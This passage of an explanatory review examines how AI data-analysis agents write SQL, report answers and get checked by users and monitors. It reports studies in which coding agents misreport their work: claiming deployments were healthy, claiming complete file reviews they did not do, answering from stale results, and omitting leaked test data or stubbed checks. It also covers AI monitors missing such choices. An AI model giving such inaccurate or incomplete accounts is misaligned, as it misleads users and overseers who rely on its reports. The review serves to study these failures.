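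Agreement among repeated attempts did better, but it measures only whether the model is consistent. If the model gets the relationship between orders and shipments wrong, it may write the same faulty join eight times, making £250 look certain. Richardson found that agreement was least informative on the simpler queries, where the attempts often agreed on a wrong answer. Having the model review its own work once raised accuracy only from 45.1% to 46.8%, yet it gave 99% of the revised queries a confidence of at least 90%.

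A second model acting as judge can compare the logic of the query with the question. Combining GPT-4o and Claude helped because they tended to miss different errors. With a score that used all the signals and a target of at most 30% risk, the system answered 27% of the questions, and 24% of those answers were wrong. No threshold based on agreement alone met even a 40% target. A business would be unlikely to accept that error rate, but the model writing the queries was weak, and a stronger one should allow more answers at lower risk. Richardson's labels come from BIRD's reference queries, so some of the queries labeled wrong were probably right.

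Judging every query with a large model costs money, so Richardson also trained smaller models as verifiers, using 6,400 labelled examples. They scored between 0.77 and 0.80 on databases used in training, but about 0.66 on new ones, below the 0.71 that GPT-4o averaged without special training. Richardson attributes the drop to the verifiers having learned surface patterns of particular databases. A verifier trained on the shop's data might learn to reject any query that joins orders to shipments, which would not help on a hospital's database. Adding more databases, using a larger model and training on a stronger judge's explanations all failed to close the gap. A trained verifier can still be the better choice for a company whose database rarely changes. With a 20% risk target on familiar databases, one answered 21% of the questions, compared with 9% for GPT-4o.

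Alrashed and colleagues tested two more specific checks. One translates the SQL back into English and compares it with the original question. The October query would become something like "add the order's amount for every shipment in October", which is visibly different from what the user asked. The other invents a small database, works out the correct answer for it, and checks whether the query returns that answer. If the invented data included an order with two shipments, the double counting would show. Their methods flagged 64% of the errors made by a leading system.

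Richardson and Sikaria found different results for joins. In Richardson's data, queries with several joins were about as accurate as queries with none, and the hard questions involved ratios, grouping and nested logic. In Sikaria's test, agents that had documentation or hand-written descriptions of the data correctly answered at most 18% of the questions that needed a join. BIRD's tidier databases may explain some of the difference. Coincidental matches may also contribute, because a join that duplicates rows goes unnoticed when the test data contain no duplicates.

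### Clarifying questions

A user who sees a low confidence score knows that something may be wrong, but not what. When the problem is the wording of the request, it is more useful to ask the user what they meant, because a judge model can only guess. DialSQL, an early system that asks for clarification, might have the user choose whether "sales" means the sales amount or the number of sales.

The user's answer settles only the meaning, though, as with datasight's questions, and the agent could still write the join that counts order 1 twice.

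Experiments in which people correct queries by answering questions have had discouraging results. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025) reviews a 2024 study by Ning and colleagues in which users tried three interfaces for repairing faulty queries. Users liked the question-and-answer dialogue least, because it often introduced new errors and quickly became frustrating. In another study the paper reviews, 30 people completed 56% of tasks correctly with MISP, which asks users to confirm individual columns and conditions, and 85% with a tool that explained the SQL in plain English and let them edit it. MISP dates from 2019, and current models can probably ask better questions.

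*BIRD-INTERACT* tests whether models ask the user questions when they need to. Its 600 tasks include ambiguous requests and follow-ups, and a program plays the user. In one setting the conversation follows a fixed pattern, while in the other the model decides whether to question the user or explore the database. The simulated user doesn't lose patience, so a high score wouldn't show that real people would tolerate the questions.

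A company can store the answer to a question to avoid asking it again. In Sikaria's test, accuracy rose from 32% to 83% when the agent received definitions of the company's metrics, extracted from SQL that its analysts had already run and checked against the data. Definitions written as SQL worked better than the same ones in English (84% against 75%), and the whole difference came from questions that needed a join. That makes sense, because an analyst's old revenue query records how to combine orders with shipments as well as what revenue means. However, a definition taken from that query will also repeat any mistake the analyst made in it.

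### Users who can read the SQL

Ipeirotis and Zheng also ran an experiment that comes closer than the coding studies to showing what confirmation achieves in a data tool. They gave 12 BIRD questions each to 20 analysts and graduate students who knew SQL. Ten wrote queries by hand in Snowflake, and the other ten used a commercial tool built on GPT-4o. The tool displayed its SQL in an editor and ran nothing until the user pressed Run.

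People using the AI tool took 31% less time per question than those who wrote their own SQL, but answered 46% of questions correctly, compared with 64%. With so few participants, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The 46% also includes one person for whom the tool timed out on 11 of the 12 questions. Without that person, it rises to 50%. Both groups produced about the same number of correct answers per hour, 4.6 with the tool and 4.2 without.

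These figures come from the revised paper. The first version, from November 2025, reported accuracy results that Ipeirotis and Zheng later couldn't trace to the raw data. They regraded every submission, and the result of the comparison reversed.

Of the 65 wrong answers from the AI group, 34 came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result. One question asked how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten people submitted a query that searched for "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also matched Douglas Adams and others with that surname and returned 39 instead of 21. Silent errors like this also accounted for 26 of the 43 wrong answers from people who wrote their own SQL.

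Recordings of participants thinking aloud suggest that they checked the AI's queries but were often satisfied with wrong answers. Among the four people whose recordings were clear enough to analyse, 10 of the 23 tasks on which they said something positive ended in a wrong answer. Everyone received $100 however well they did, which may have encouraged quick acceptance. But each question also came with a hint about which columns to use, which real users don't get.

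The 46% doesn't measure how often users caught bad queries, because the tool didn't log the SQL that the model first proposed. A correct submission could be a good query that the user accepted or a bad one that the user repaired. Ipeirotis and Zheng therefore state that their data can't show whether people catch a query that runs without error but returns a wrong answer. They propose planting known errors in the generated SQL and measuring how often users stop them.

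## What a final answer tells users, and how its wording affects trust

The people who used the AI tool in Ipeirotis and Zheng's experiment could see the SQL and still submitted many wrong answers. Under auto-execute, a user may see only the final answer, such as "Revenue from orders shipped in October was £250." That sentence doesn't include the query, database or assumptions. Readers have to infer these, and can easily assume that the tool did more than it did.

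### Five things a reader may assume

Only the first assumption in this table follows from the fact that the tool ran a query.

| Assumption | Does auto-execution support it? | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The query ran | Yes, if the figure came from that query | The tool's log |
| It ran on the right data | No | The name of the database and the time of its last update |
| The task is complete | No | A comparison of the result with each part of the request |
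| The figure answers the question | No | A check of the query by someone who knows what the shop means by revenue |
| Somebody or something checked the answer | No | A record of who checked what |

Even the first assumption may not hold, because the model writes the sentence. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (Rocchia, 2026) describes a test scenario in which an agent runs one query and then a broader one whose results never come back. The user asks a question that only the broader query could answer. An honest agent reports that the answer isn't available yet, but some agents answer from the older, narrower result. At the shop, that could mean running a query for the first week's revenue and presenting the result as the total for October.

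The same SQL also returns different figures from different copies of a database. On a test copy made on 15 October, the October query would return £100, because only one of the three shipments had gone out by then. Coding agents make a similar mistake. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sent a fix to a live system and reported it "deployed and healthy". The health check was real, but it applied to the older version because the fix wasn't running yet.

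The end of an agent's loop doesn't show that the task is complete, either. In another of Yang's cases, an agent raised a default limit from 100 search results to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see every serious finding, but the user's search page still requested 100. Similarly, someone who asks a data agent for "all late orders" could get a shortened list with no sign that rows are missing.

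The fourth assumption fails in the October example because the correct figure was £150. Whether the fifth holds depends partly on the tool's settings. If a classifier approved the query, it checked only whether to let the agent run it. If the tool asks for confirmation, a person has at least pressed a button to approve the query, but most of Anthropic's testers did the same for a dangerous command.

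### How tools describe automatic answers

The checkbox "Auto-execute query and provide complete analysis" promises that the tool will run the query, which it does, and that the analysis will be complete, which depends on what "complete" means. *AI Complete Automation Workflow* describes five stages: interpreting the request, writing the SQL, running it, drawing insights from the result and making charts. The analysis is complete in the sense that the tool goes through all five without pausing, but a user could reasonably take the word to mean that the analysis leaves nothing out.

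The help page also promises twice that the tool will run the query "safely", but doesn't explain how. That promise covers at most the shop's tables, not the £250.

After the run, the user can read sections called Business Insights and Recommendations, which are further removed from the query than the figure itself. A manager can act on a recommendation to order more stock without being reminded that it depends on a JOIN. The tool lets users copy the SQL into an editor and invites them to rate its accuracy, completeness and usability from one to five stars, but someone who can't read SQL can only rate how plausible the answer looks.

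Deepnote's *Generative analysis*, a help page with screenshots from March 2024, promises more. Deepnote makes a data notebook, in which users combine code, text and results. In Generate mode, its AI writes code and waits for the user to run it. In Auto AI mode, it also runs the code, tries to fix any errors it encounters, and continues "until it gets the job done", even if the user closes Deepnote. But double counting an order produces no error message, so it wouldn't prompt the AI to fix anything.

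Databricks is more open about mistakes. It warns that AI models can misunderstand what users want and give incorrect answers, and advises, "Review and test AI-generated code before you run it." This advice conflicts with Genie Code's default, which lets a classifier approve actions, so the code may already have run by the time the user sees it.

Another weakness of general disclaimers is that they appear with right and wrong answers alike, so they don't help users tell which figures to doubt. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) cites a study by Virk and Liu in which people who don't program often missed critical flaws in AI-generated analyses, even after an explicit warning that the AI makes mistakes.

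### What "trusted" and "verified" labels certify

Some tools mark certain answers as more reliable than others. In Genie, the Databricks chat tool, an author can save an example query with a blank for a value such as the month. If the author has verified the query's exact logic, Databricks calls it a trusted asset, and Genie marks any response that uses it "Trusted". According to Databricks, the label means the response is based on a vetted query. Users can see the SQL and the values that filled the blanks. In an older version of its documentation, Databricks described the label as "an extra layer of assurance to the accuracy of the results".

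A person has therefore checked the query, which is not true of most automatic answers. But they checked it before the user asked the question, and Genie determines whether the query fits. Suppose the shop's analyst has vetted a query for revenue by the month in which customers placed their orders. If a user asks about orders shipped in October and Genie uses that query, the answer could be labeled "Trusted" and still use the wrong date. Any mistake in the analyst's query would also carry over to the answer, under the same label.

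Verification in Snowflake is further removed from the answer. Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst Verified Query Repository* describes a collection of questions paired with SQL queries. Cortex Analyst uses relevant pairs when it turns similar plain-English questions into SQL. A person may have verified the example, but the SQL that runs can be new. Snowflake's *Improving accuracy with AI* recommends the same "gold" queries for its newer Cortex Agents. The shop's questions about ordered and shipped revenue are similar enough that an example for one could mislead the agent about the other.

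In Microsoft's Power BI, a "verified answer" is a chart that an author approved in advance and linked to phrases that users are likely to type. As in Genie, the software still has to match a new question to the approved material. Power BI also has a "certified" badge, which an organisation's authorised reviewers give to datasets and reports that meet its standards. The badge covers the data, but not what an AI model later concludes from it. From any of these labels, a user can tell that someone approved something used to produce the answer, but not that anyone looked at the figure given for their question.

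### What final reports leave out

A one-sentence answer must omit almost everything the agent did. Coding agents write longer reports, which researchers have compared with full records of the work. These comparisons are the closest available evidence for data agents.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,851 real coding sessions and found that final reports referred to about one action in eleven. That isn't necessarily a fault, since few users want to hear about every file the agent opened. It is more worrying that the further agents departed from their stated plans, the more their reports resembled the plan rather than the work, although this wasn't true of reports overall. For example, a data agent that planned to count each order once but then wrote a different query might still report that it counted each order once.

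*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information is lost in coding agents' reports by asking AI models, acting as supervisors, 4,799 questions about 37 coding tasks. Models that read the full record scored 92.7%, while those that read only the agent's reports scored 52.0%. The gap was still 36.1 percentage points on a sample of questions that two other models both judged relevant to supervision. Human supervisors might score higher or lower.

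The agents themselves scored 93.6% when asked directly, so a user who asks a data agent which date column it used may get a correct answer. But if the agent's final answer is only "£250", the user has little reason to ask.

Yang and colleagues found that 162 of 435 coding reports (37.2%) contained at least one claim that the record didn't support. This count includes claims that went beyond the evidence but weren't necessarily false. They also studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user objected. Of these, 69.3% overstated what the agent had achieved, sometimes after real edits and passing tests. Users may notice this kind of claim most readily because the promised feature doesn't work, whereas they may never notice a wrong revenue figure. Yang and colleagues drew on the same public collection of sessions as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, so the two studies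 aren't independent.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler claim, that an agent had read the files it was supposed to review. They gave 12 models sets of files small enough to read in full and asked each to explain the scope of its review. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent read nothing from at least one file. The agent explicitly claimed full coverage in 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%, and disclosed it in only about a fifth.

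Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read from every file. The models tested included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, and newer ones may report their work more accurately. But the test didn't depend on broken tools or trick questions, and a data agent asked to check every table for duplicates could fail in the same way.

### Unreported choices in AgentMonBench

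The agent that wrote the October query also added an order's full amount once for each shipment, without mentioning that choice. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, October 2026) introduced AgentMonBench, a benchmark that mainly tests whether AI monitors can find where an agent made consequential choices that users may need to verify.

The benchmark has three parts with 100 software examples each. In the first, the monitor looks for behaviour that the task's instructions left unspecified. In the second, it has to find five changes that contradict a program's documentation even though the existing tests pass. In the third, it reads a real coding session up to the point where the user objected to an earlier decision, and has to identify that decision.

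Eight models attempted the third part. When they read the original record, their average scores for identifying the decision ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. Sun and colleagues' method of grouping related evidence helped most models, but the best score was still only 0.52. In the failures that Sun and colleagues examined from three of the models, the monitor had always received the relevant events. An automated reviewer can therefore miss what matters even when it has access to a full log.

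False alarms are a problem too. In a separate test with the grouped evidence, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of sessions that contained a decision worth disclosing, but also 84% of those that didn't. GLM-5.3 flagged 54% and 16%, respectively. A tool that put a warning on nearly every answer would have the same weakness as a general disclaimer.

Five tasks provide more direct evidence about final reports. The coding agent Codex carried out each task twice, once normally and once with a review system built on Sun's method. The table describes the reports from the normal runs.

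| Task | What Codex reported | What the user needed to know |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a setting for a classifier | Higher accuracy, and its assumption that accuracy mattered most | The plan had set no priority, and the share of true cases found fell from 100% to 33% |
| Compare a new search method with an old one | A better result, and a change in how the program ran | The change had also altered the randomisation |
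| Choose the best version of a model | A gain of 3.33 percentage points | Some training data came from the data used to test it |
| Speed up a program and check its link to an outside service | The connection checks passed | The checks reused a stored response and never contacted the service |
| Compare two training methods | The new method scored higher | It had 167 tuning attempts, while the old one had a single run |

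Four of the five reports omitted the main problem. In the first task, Codex did explain its assumption, but only after choosing the setting. With the review system, it asked beforehand, and the user picked accuracy, the same priority Codex had assumed. An unreported choice doesn't always lead to a wrong result either. When Codex corrected the randomisation in the second task and reran the comparison, the new method still performed better.

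Sun and colleagues built the five tasks from publicly documented failures and ran each version once. The cases show how a report can be accurate in most details and still mislead, but not how often this happens. The first case is closest to the October question, because "best-performing" and "revenue" both sound precise but can be calculated in more than one way.

### Experiments on wording and trust

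Researchers have tested how wording affects people's response to AI, though mostly outside data tools. *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?* (Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett, 2019) studied an assistant that detected meeting requests in emails with 50% accuracy. Preparing people for its mistakes made them more willing to accept it. That helps a company keep its users, but it doesn't mean they will catch the assistant's errors.

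Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied reliance on wrong answers in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* by asking 404 people medical questions and letting some of them consult answers from a fictional AI search engine. When those answers expressed doubt in the first person, as in "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the system less and got more questions right. Impersonal doubt, as in "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Even with the first-person wording, people still relied on some wrong answers.

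*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with a model's usual explanations. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. Matching the wording to the model's own confidence reduced this overestimation. If the same holds for data tools, adding insights and recommendations to an answer of £250 could make users more confident in the figure without improving its accuracy.

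Expressions of doubt, like low confidence scores, help only if they tend to appear with wrong answers, but the model that Richardson tested was confident about nearly all of its revised queries. If an answer states a specific assumption, such as which orders the query includes, the reader can check it even when the model is confident.

Users may not reward that kind of detail. *DSArena* (2026) found systematic differences in how people and AI judges rate data analyses. It suggests that people often look for the key findings quickly and value clear figures and tables, while AI judges favour stated limitations and validation checks. A company that adjusts its product to user ratings could therefore remove caveats that its users need.

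No published experiment appears to have varied the wording of a data tool's final answer and measured whether people noticed a wrong figure. Ipeirotis and Zheng studied a real data tool, but all its users saw the same interface. Nobody knows whether "complete analysis" or a "Trusted" label makes people more likely to accept the £250 figure. A direct test would give several groups the same faulty answer with different wording and count how many people in each group found the double counting.

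### Trust and willingness to delegate

Such an experiment would have to measure what people do, because the trust they report can differ from how they act. Pochampally and colleagues had 20 computer science students complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 their trust and how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting.

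In one task, the agent wrote an email to a professor and sent it without a preview. Trust averaged 3.10 for this task, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 for the others. The students' wish to approve the agent's action averaged 4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85. All 20 students raised the lack of confirmation as a concern, including one who acknowledged telling the agent to send the email. The students also rated this task as the least successful, so some of the lost trust may reflect the quality of the work. They were much more relaxed when the agent checked which assignment file to submit, where a mistake could have affected a grade but they could still look at the file before submitting it.

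Finding a payment deadline in a folder of documents was the task most like the October question. Students had little desire to approve the search beforehand (2.85) but wanted somewhat more to check the result (3.45). Auto-executing reads fits those preferences if the tool makes the result easy to check. The students also cared about what the agent reported. In the scheduling task, eight of them were surprised that the agent had created a file, and one complained that it "failed to mention" this.

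In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026), 56 engineering students judged AI answers to questions about videos. After each of seven answers, the students rated their trust from 0 to 4, then chose whether they would reject the AI's help on a similar task, use it and verify the output, or delegate the task fully.

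Students reported high trust (a rating of 3 or 4) in 217 of the 392 trials, but in 172 of those (79.3%) they still chose to verify the output or reject the AI's help instead of delegating fully. They delegated fully in 12% of trials with a trust rating of 3 and in 42% of trials with a rating of 4. When a student's trust rose by one point above their own average, the odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation rose about fifteenfold.

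The 79.3% probably overstates how often people would check in practice. The question was about a future task, so students could choose "use with verification" without having to verify anything. They also became more willing to delegate as the session went on, although their trust showed no similar rise. This could reflect familiarity or fatigue, and the study can't separate the two. A data tool's users may intend to check the SQL behind an answer and still paste £250 into an email without checking it.

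### A final answer for the October question

A better final answer would describe what the query did in terms that someone at the shop can check. Asking the agent to fill in a form isn't enough, because when Rocchia had agents complete a structured record alongside their prose, with a place to list unresolved matters, the record mirrored the prose. An instruction to be honest may help more. Rocchia cites earlier research in which adding "Be honest in your response." substantially increased disclosure in most of eight scenarios. Such an instruction still can't make an agent disclose a mistake it hasn't noticed.

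The tool's software should therefore supply the facts it can record, such as the database, the time, the tables and whether anyone reviewed the query. It can also run a second query to count the rows that went into the total and the different orders among them. The agent then only has to explain its assumptions.

The details need to be specific. When Xu and colleagues added a bare mention of a missing fact to a report, their AI readers did no better at answering questions about it. Adding the supporting evidence improved their scores by 18.9 percentage points compared with the mention alone. The statement "Some orders may have several shipments" is a bare mention and needs evidence, such as a count of three rows from two orders.

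For the faulty October query, the final answer could read:

> The query returned £250 in revenue for orders shipped in October 2026. It read the orders and shipments tables in the shop's live database at 09:14 on 2 November 2026, and changed nothing. It added an order's full amount for each October shipment. The total includes three rows from two orders, so at least one order is counted more than once. Revenue here means the amount stored for each order, with no adjustment for tax, refunds or cancellations. No person has reviewed the query or this result.

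This wording is untested, and some users will read only the first line, but anyone who reads the third paragraph can spot the mistake without knowing SQL. If a classifier approved the query, the tool could add that the classifier checked only whether the agent was allowed to run it. If an analyst reviews the query later, the tool can replace the last sentence with the analyst's name and what they checked, since an analyst who confirmed the join may not have considered whether revenue should include tax.

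## How people check finished analyses, and interfaces that help them

A user who reads that the £250 came from "three rows from two orders" still has to notice that the figure is wrong. Two experiments from October 2026 looked at what people do with an agent's finished work. The first gave programmers code with hidden mistakes. Each task had a right answer, so the researchers could count what people missed, although the study wasn't about data tools. The second involved data analysts, but their choices had no single right answer.

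### Checks that don't expose the mistake

*Looks Fine to Me* reports a controlled experiment in which 36 people who knew at least basic Python completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a mistake that the study's automatic checks caught in two others, and had a silent defect that passed the checks in the remaining two. Participants could submit only code that passed the checks, but the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and question the agent.

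Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). For 34 of the 43 they missed (79%), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had resolved the defect. In the second half of the session, for example, average confidence was 4.22 for resolved defects and 3.94 for missed ones.

Few people had skipped checking altogether. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

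| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the required one | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants resolved two more defects without going through all these stages, which brings the total to 28.

The biggest drop comes after the first row. In 23 cases, participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" the code without saying what to look for. One task shows why such checks failed. The agent had to add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and leave out cancelled charges, but its code ignored refunds. An example without a refund doesn't expose the defect because the code still returns the right total. A test with a cancelled charge is specific to the task,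 but it doesn't expose the defect either because the code handles cancellations correctly. A test with an approved charge and an equal refund does expose it, since the total should be zero and the code returns the full charge.

A check can therefore expose a mistake only if correct and faulty code would give different results. Rerunning the October query returns the same £250. Changing the dates to September correctly returns no revenue, and checking that every shipment in the result left in October also finds nothing wrong. The shop's analyst needs to test an order that went out in two shipments, but won't think of that test without first suspecting that such orders might cause trouble.

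How often people thought of the right test depended heavily on the task. Participants resolved the refund defect in nine of 12 attempts, but resolved a defect in a program for merging overlapping classes in only one of 12. That program wrongly merged two classes when one began at the exact moment the other ended. The instructions mention refunds, which are also familiar from everyday life, whereas an exact boundary is easy to overlook. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends on which defects the researchers planted.

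In five cases, participants produced output that exposed the defect but didn't recognise what it meant. A user who scrolls past two rows for order 1 could also miss what they mean.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on defects they resolved and 5.8 on those they missed. Some of the extra time presumably went on fixing the code after they had found the problem, so the gap doesn't show how much more checking a user would need. Advanced programmers resolved 57.1% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39.1% and beginners 16.7%, although only seven participants were advanced and six were beginners. The resolution rate showed no such relationship with experience using AI agents.

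Participants caught 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 18 of 35 in the second. Between the rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had done. In the second round they checked about as often and their confidence barely changed, but they were better at recognising a defect. Practice and the feedback could each explain some of the improvement.

A visible failure may also make people more careful for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the drop is real, it is a problem for data tools, where an error like the one in the October query may follow weeks of correct answers.

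Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful than their confidence ratings. They rated themselves as more thorough on tasks where they caught the defect (4.14 out of 5) than on those where they missed it (3.49), and this held when researchers compared the same person's two tasks. Asking users "How carefully did you check this?" might therefore be more informative than asking "Are you sure?", provided the tool compares each answer with that user's usual rating.

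The tasks were short and the participants had nothing at stake, and at least one said they would have checked more if the work had mattered. But they also had clear written requirements to check against, which the user who asks about October revenue doesn't have.

### Adopting the agent's preferences

When an agent does an analysis, people usually assume that the expert still makes the important decisions. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes this as a division of labour in which the agent writes the code and does the calculations, while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tests this assumption in a randomised experiment.

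They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with whether one thing causes another. Each worked with Claude Code on data from a fictional farming cooperative. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme had raised farms' productivity, then recommend extending the programme to every farm or ending it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the study's diagram of the choices they faced along the way:

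| Decision | Option A or B |
|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per operating cost, or crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between them, or compare their changes over time |
| Which farms to assess | The full membership, or only enrolled farms |
| How to weight them | By production, or equally |

A coin flip determined which option the participant's agent would favour for each decision and for the final recommendation, but participants didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a report in the German trade press, the agent had hidden instructions to stay honest, not to falsify any data, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

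KIberblick reports that, on the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Already having a view protected participants only partly, since they still switched in 60% of the cases where the agent disagreed with them.

The effect on the final recommendation is less clear. The agent's preference for extending or ending the programme moved that choice by an estimated 17 percentage points, which could have been due to chance (p = 0.069). But the four earlier decisions had already settled much of the recommendation by the time participants reached it. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for those decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

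Herdağdelen and colleagues found that participants could afterwards correctly remember most of what they had decided, and that over half felt the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When explaining their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. A manager who asked these analysts to justify their figures would have heard sound reasons but had little idea where they came from.

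The researchers had picked choices with two defensible options, so following the agent wasn't a mistake in the way that missing a silent defect is. Many participants probably had no opinion until the agent offered one. According to KIberblick, in 77% of decisions the agent stated its preference before the participant took a position, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Accepting a suggestion is reasonable for someone who is undecided between two defensible methods.

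The harm comes when other people treat the result as independent judgement. Without assigned preferences, the agent made the same five choices in 91% of test runs. If ten companies ask it to analyse similar data, their reports may agree because the agent tends to make the same choices, and a reader could mistake this for ten experts reaching the same conclusion.

The case for using the agent is also strong. *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with the agent. An analyst who gave up the agent to protect their independence would probably make more errors.

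The trial may not reflect ordinary use. The researchers told the agent to argue for one side, and it might argue less persistently by default. The trial used only one task, with artificial data, and the participants knew the methods but not farming. People who know their own company's business may hold firmer views. The researchers also registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started.

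The October question involves a choice of this kind as well as an error. Suppose half of an order ships on 30 October and the rest on 2 November. The shop could count the whole order in October or split its value between the two months, and accountants could defend either. If the agent says it counted the whole order in October "because that is when fulfilment began", the analyst is likely to agree and may later give a manager the same reason. No test will flag the choice as a mistake. To avoid steering the analyst, the tool would have to present both options with the best argument for each, or ask for the analyst's choice before showing the agent's. Herdağdelen and colleagues see a need for ways to measure this deference and help experts recognise it.

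### Editing the plan before execution

The earliest point at which an interface can involve the user is the plan. Cocoa, a research prototype that Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024), in *Cocoa*, designed for scientists searching the literature, puts the plan inside the user's own document. The user highlights a question and the agent proposes a list of steps. The user can then do the following:

- rewrite, add or delete a step, as in any bulleted list
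- assign a step to themselves or to the agent
- run the steps one at a time, or all together
- open a finished step and correct its output before the next step uses it

If an edit makes the later steps irrelevant, Cocoa replaces them with new ones. The design borrows from data notebooks.

In the lab study, 16 researchers used both Cocoa and an ordinary chat window with the same agent to work on questions from their own projects. They rated Cocoa easier to steer (a median of 4 out of 5, versus 3 for chat). For ease of use, the medians were 4 for Cocoa and 4.5 for chat, a difference that could be due to chance. They gave both systems the same rating for general usefulness.

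Sessions lasted about 25 minutes in each condition, so the study can't show whether Cocoa makes a task take longer. It does show where the time went:

| Activity | Cocoa | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, or asking the agent for new work | 21.5% | 17.4% |
| Correcting output or doing steps by hand | 15.2% | 3.1% |
| Reading output | 33.6% | 54.1% |

People spent roughly nine minutes of a Cocoa session planning and correcting, compared with five minutes of a chat session, and they spent correspondingly less time reading with Cocoa. The study didn't measure what they would have noticed while reading, so it's unclear whether this is an improvement.

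When participants used Cocoa in the lab, they edited 28 of the 86 steps and added 12, but accepted most of what the agent proposed. They also gave nearly all the steps to the agent, partly out of curiosity about what it could do. When seven of them used Cocoa for a week on real projects, they kept more steps for themselves, particularly those that required judgement. A short test of a data tool could similarly understate how much control people want once they know the tool.

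Reading the plan wouldn't expose the double counting in the October query. A plan such as "find orders shipped in October, then add up their amounts" is what the user wants, and the error appears only when the agent turns the plan into a join. Running the plan step by step would help, because the first step's output lists order 1 twice, and the user would see this before the agent computed a total. Several of Cocoa's users chose to run steps one at a time because a mistake in an early step would spoil everything after it.

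Microsoft's Magentic-UI, which Mozannar and colleagues described in 2025, offers a similar editable plan for an agent that browses the web and runs code. The user can change the plan before the agent starts, interrupt the agent while it works, or take over the browser. The agent also asks for approval before actions that may be hard to reverse. In a test on general questions that require several steps, the agent answered 30.3% correctly alone and 51.9% with help from a simulated user who had extra information about each task. It asked for help in only about 10% of tasks, so a few relevant facts can improve accuracy considerably. But the simulated user always had relevant information, and a real user of a data tool may not know which fact the agent lacks.

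Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by He and colleagues in which involving users during execution significantly improved an agent's performance but placed a high mental load on them. The rejection rates in Claude Code suggest that people are willing to object to plans, so the main difficulty is giving them a plan that contains the doubtful decision.

### Editing the agent's assumptions

A plan describes what the agent will do, but the double counting comes from an assumption the agent made about the data. Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2024) built two data analysis prototypes that show users such assumptions. Stepwise divides the task into small steps and shows editable assumptions beside the code for each. Phasewise covers the whole task at once, and the user edits first the assumptions about the input and output, then the plan, and finally the code.

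Eighteen people tried Stepwise, Phasewise and a chat interface. They reported more control with Stepwise and Phasewise than with chat, and found it easier to check and correct the analysis. These are participants' own ratings, and the confidence ratings in *Looks Fine to Me* show how badly people can misjudge what they catch. The models of 2024 also made many mistakes that current ones don't, so users today would have fewer assumptions to correct and more reason to skip checking them.

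For the October question, an agent might list these:

1. "Shipped in October" refers to `shipped_on`.
2. Revenue is the amount stored for each order, including any tax.
3. Each order has one shipment.

Anyone in the shop's warehouse could immediately reject the third assumption without knowing SQL. Of the designs that involve the user before execution, this one has the best chance of preventing the error. But it works only if the agent lists the assumption, and an agent that had considered split shipments would probably have written a better query. A more reliable tool would generate the question from the data. Before joining two tables, it could count the shipments for each order and display, "One of the two orders has more than one shipment. Should its amount count once?"

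Asking about each assumption also gives the user more to read before getting a figure. Three lines are manageable, but a query that joins eight tables could rest on 30 assumptions, most of them obviously true. People would presumably skim them as they skim permission prompts. The tool could show only the assumptions that the data contradict or that would noticeably change the result if wrong. In the shop example, it would ask about split shipments, because the answer changes revenue by £100, and leave out an assumption about time zones if no shipment left near midnight.

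### Following the analysis as it runs

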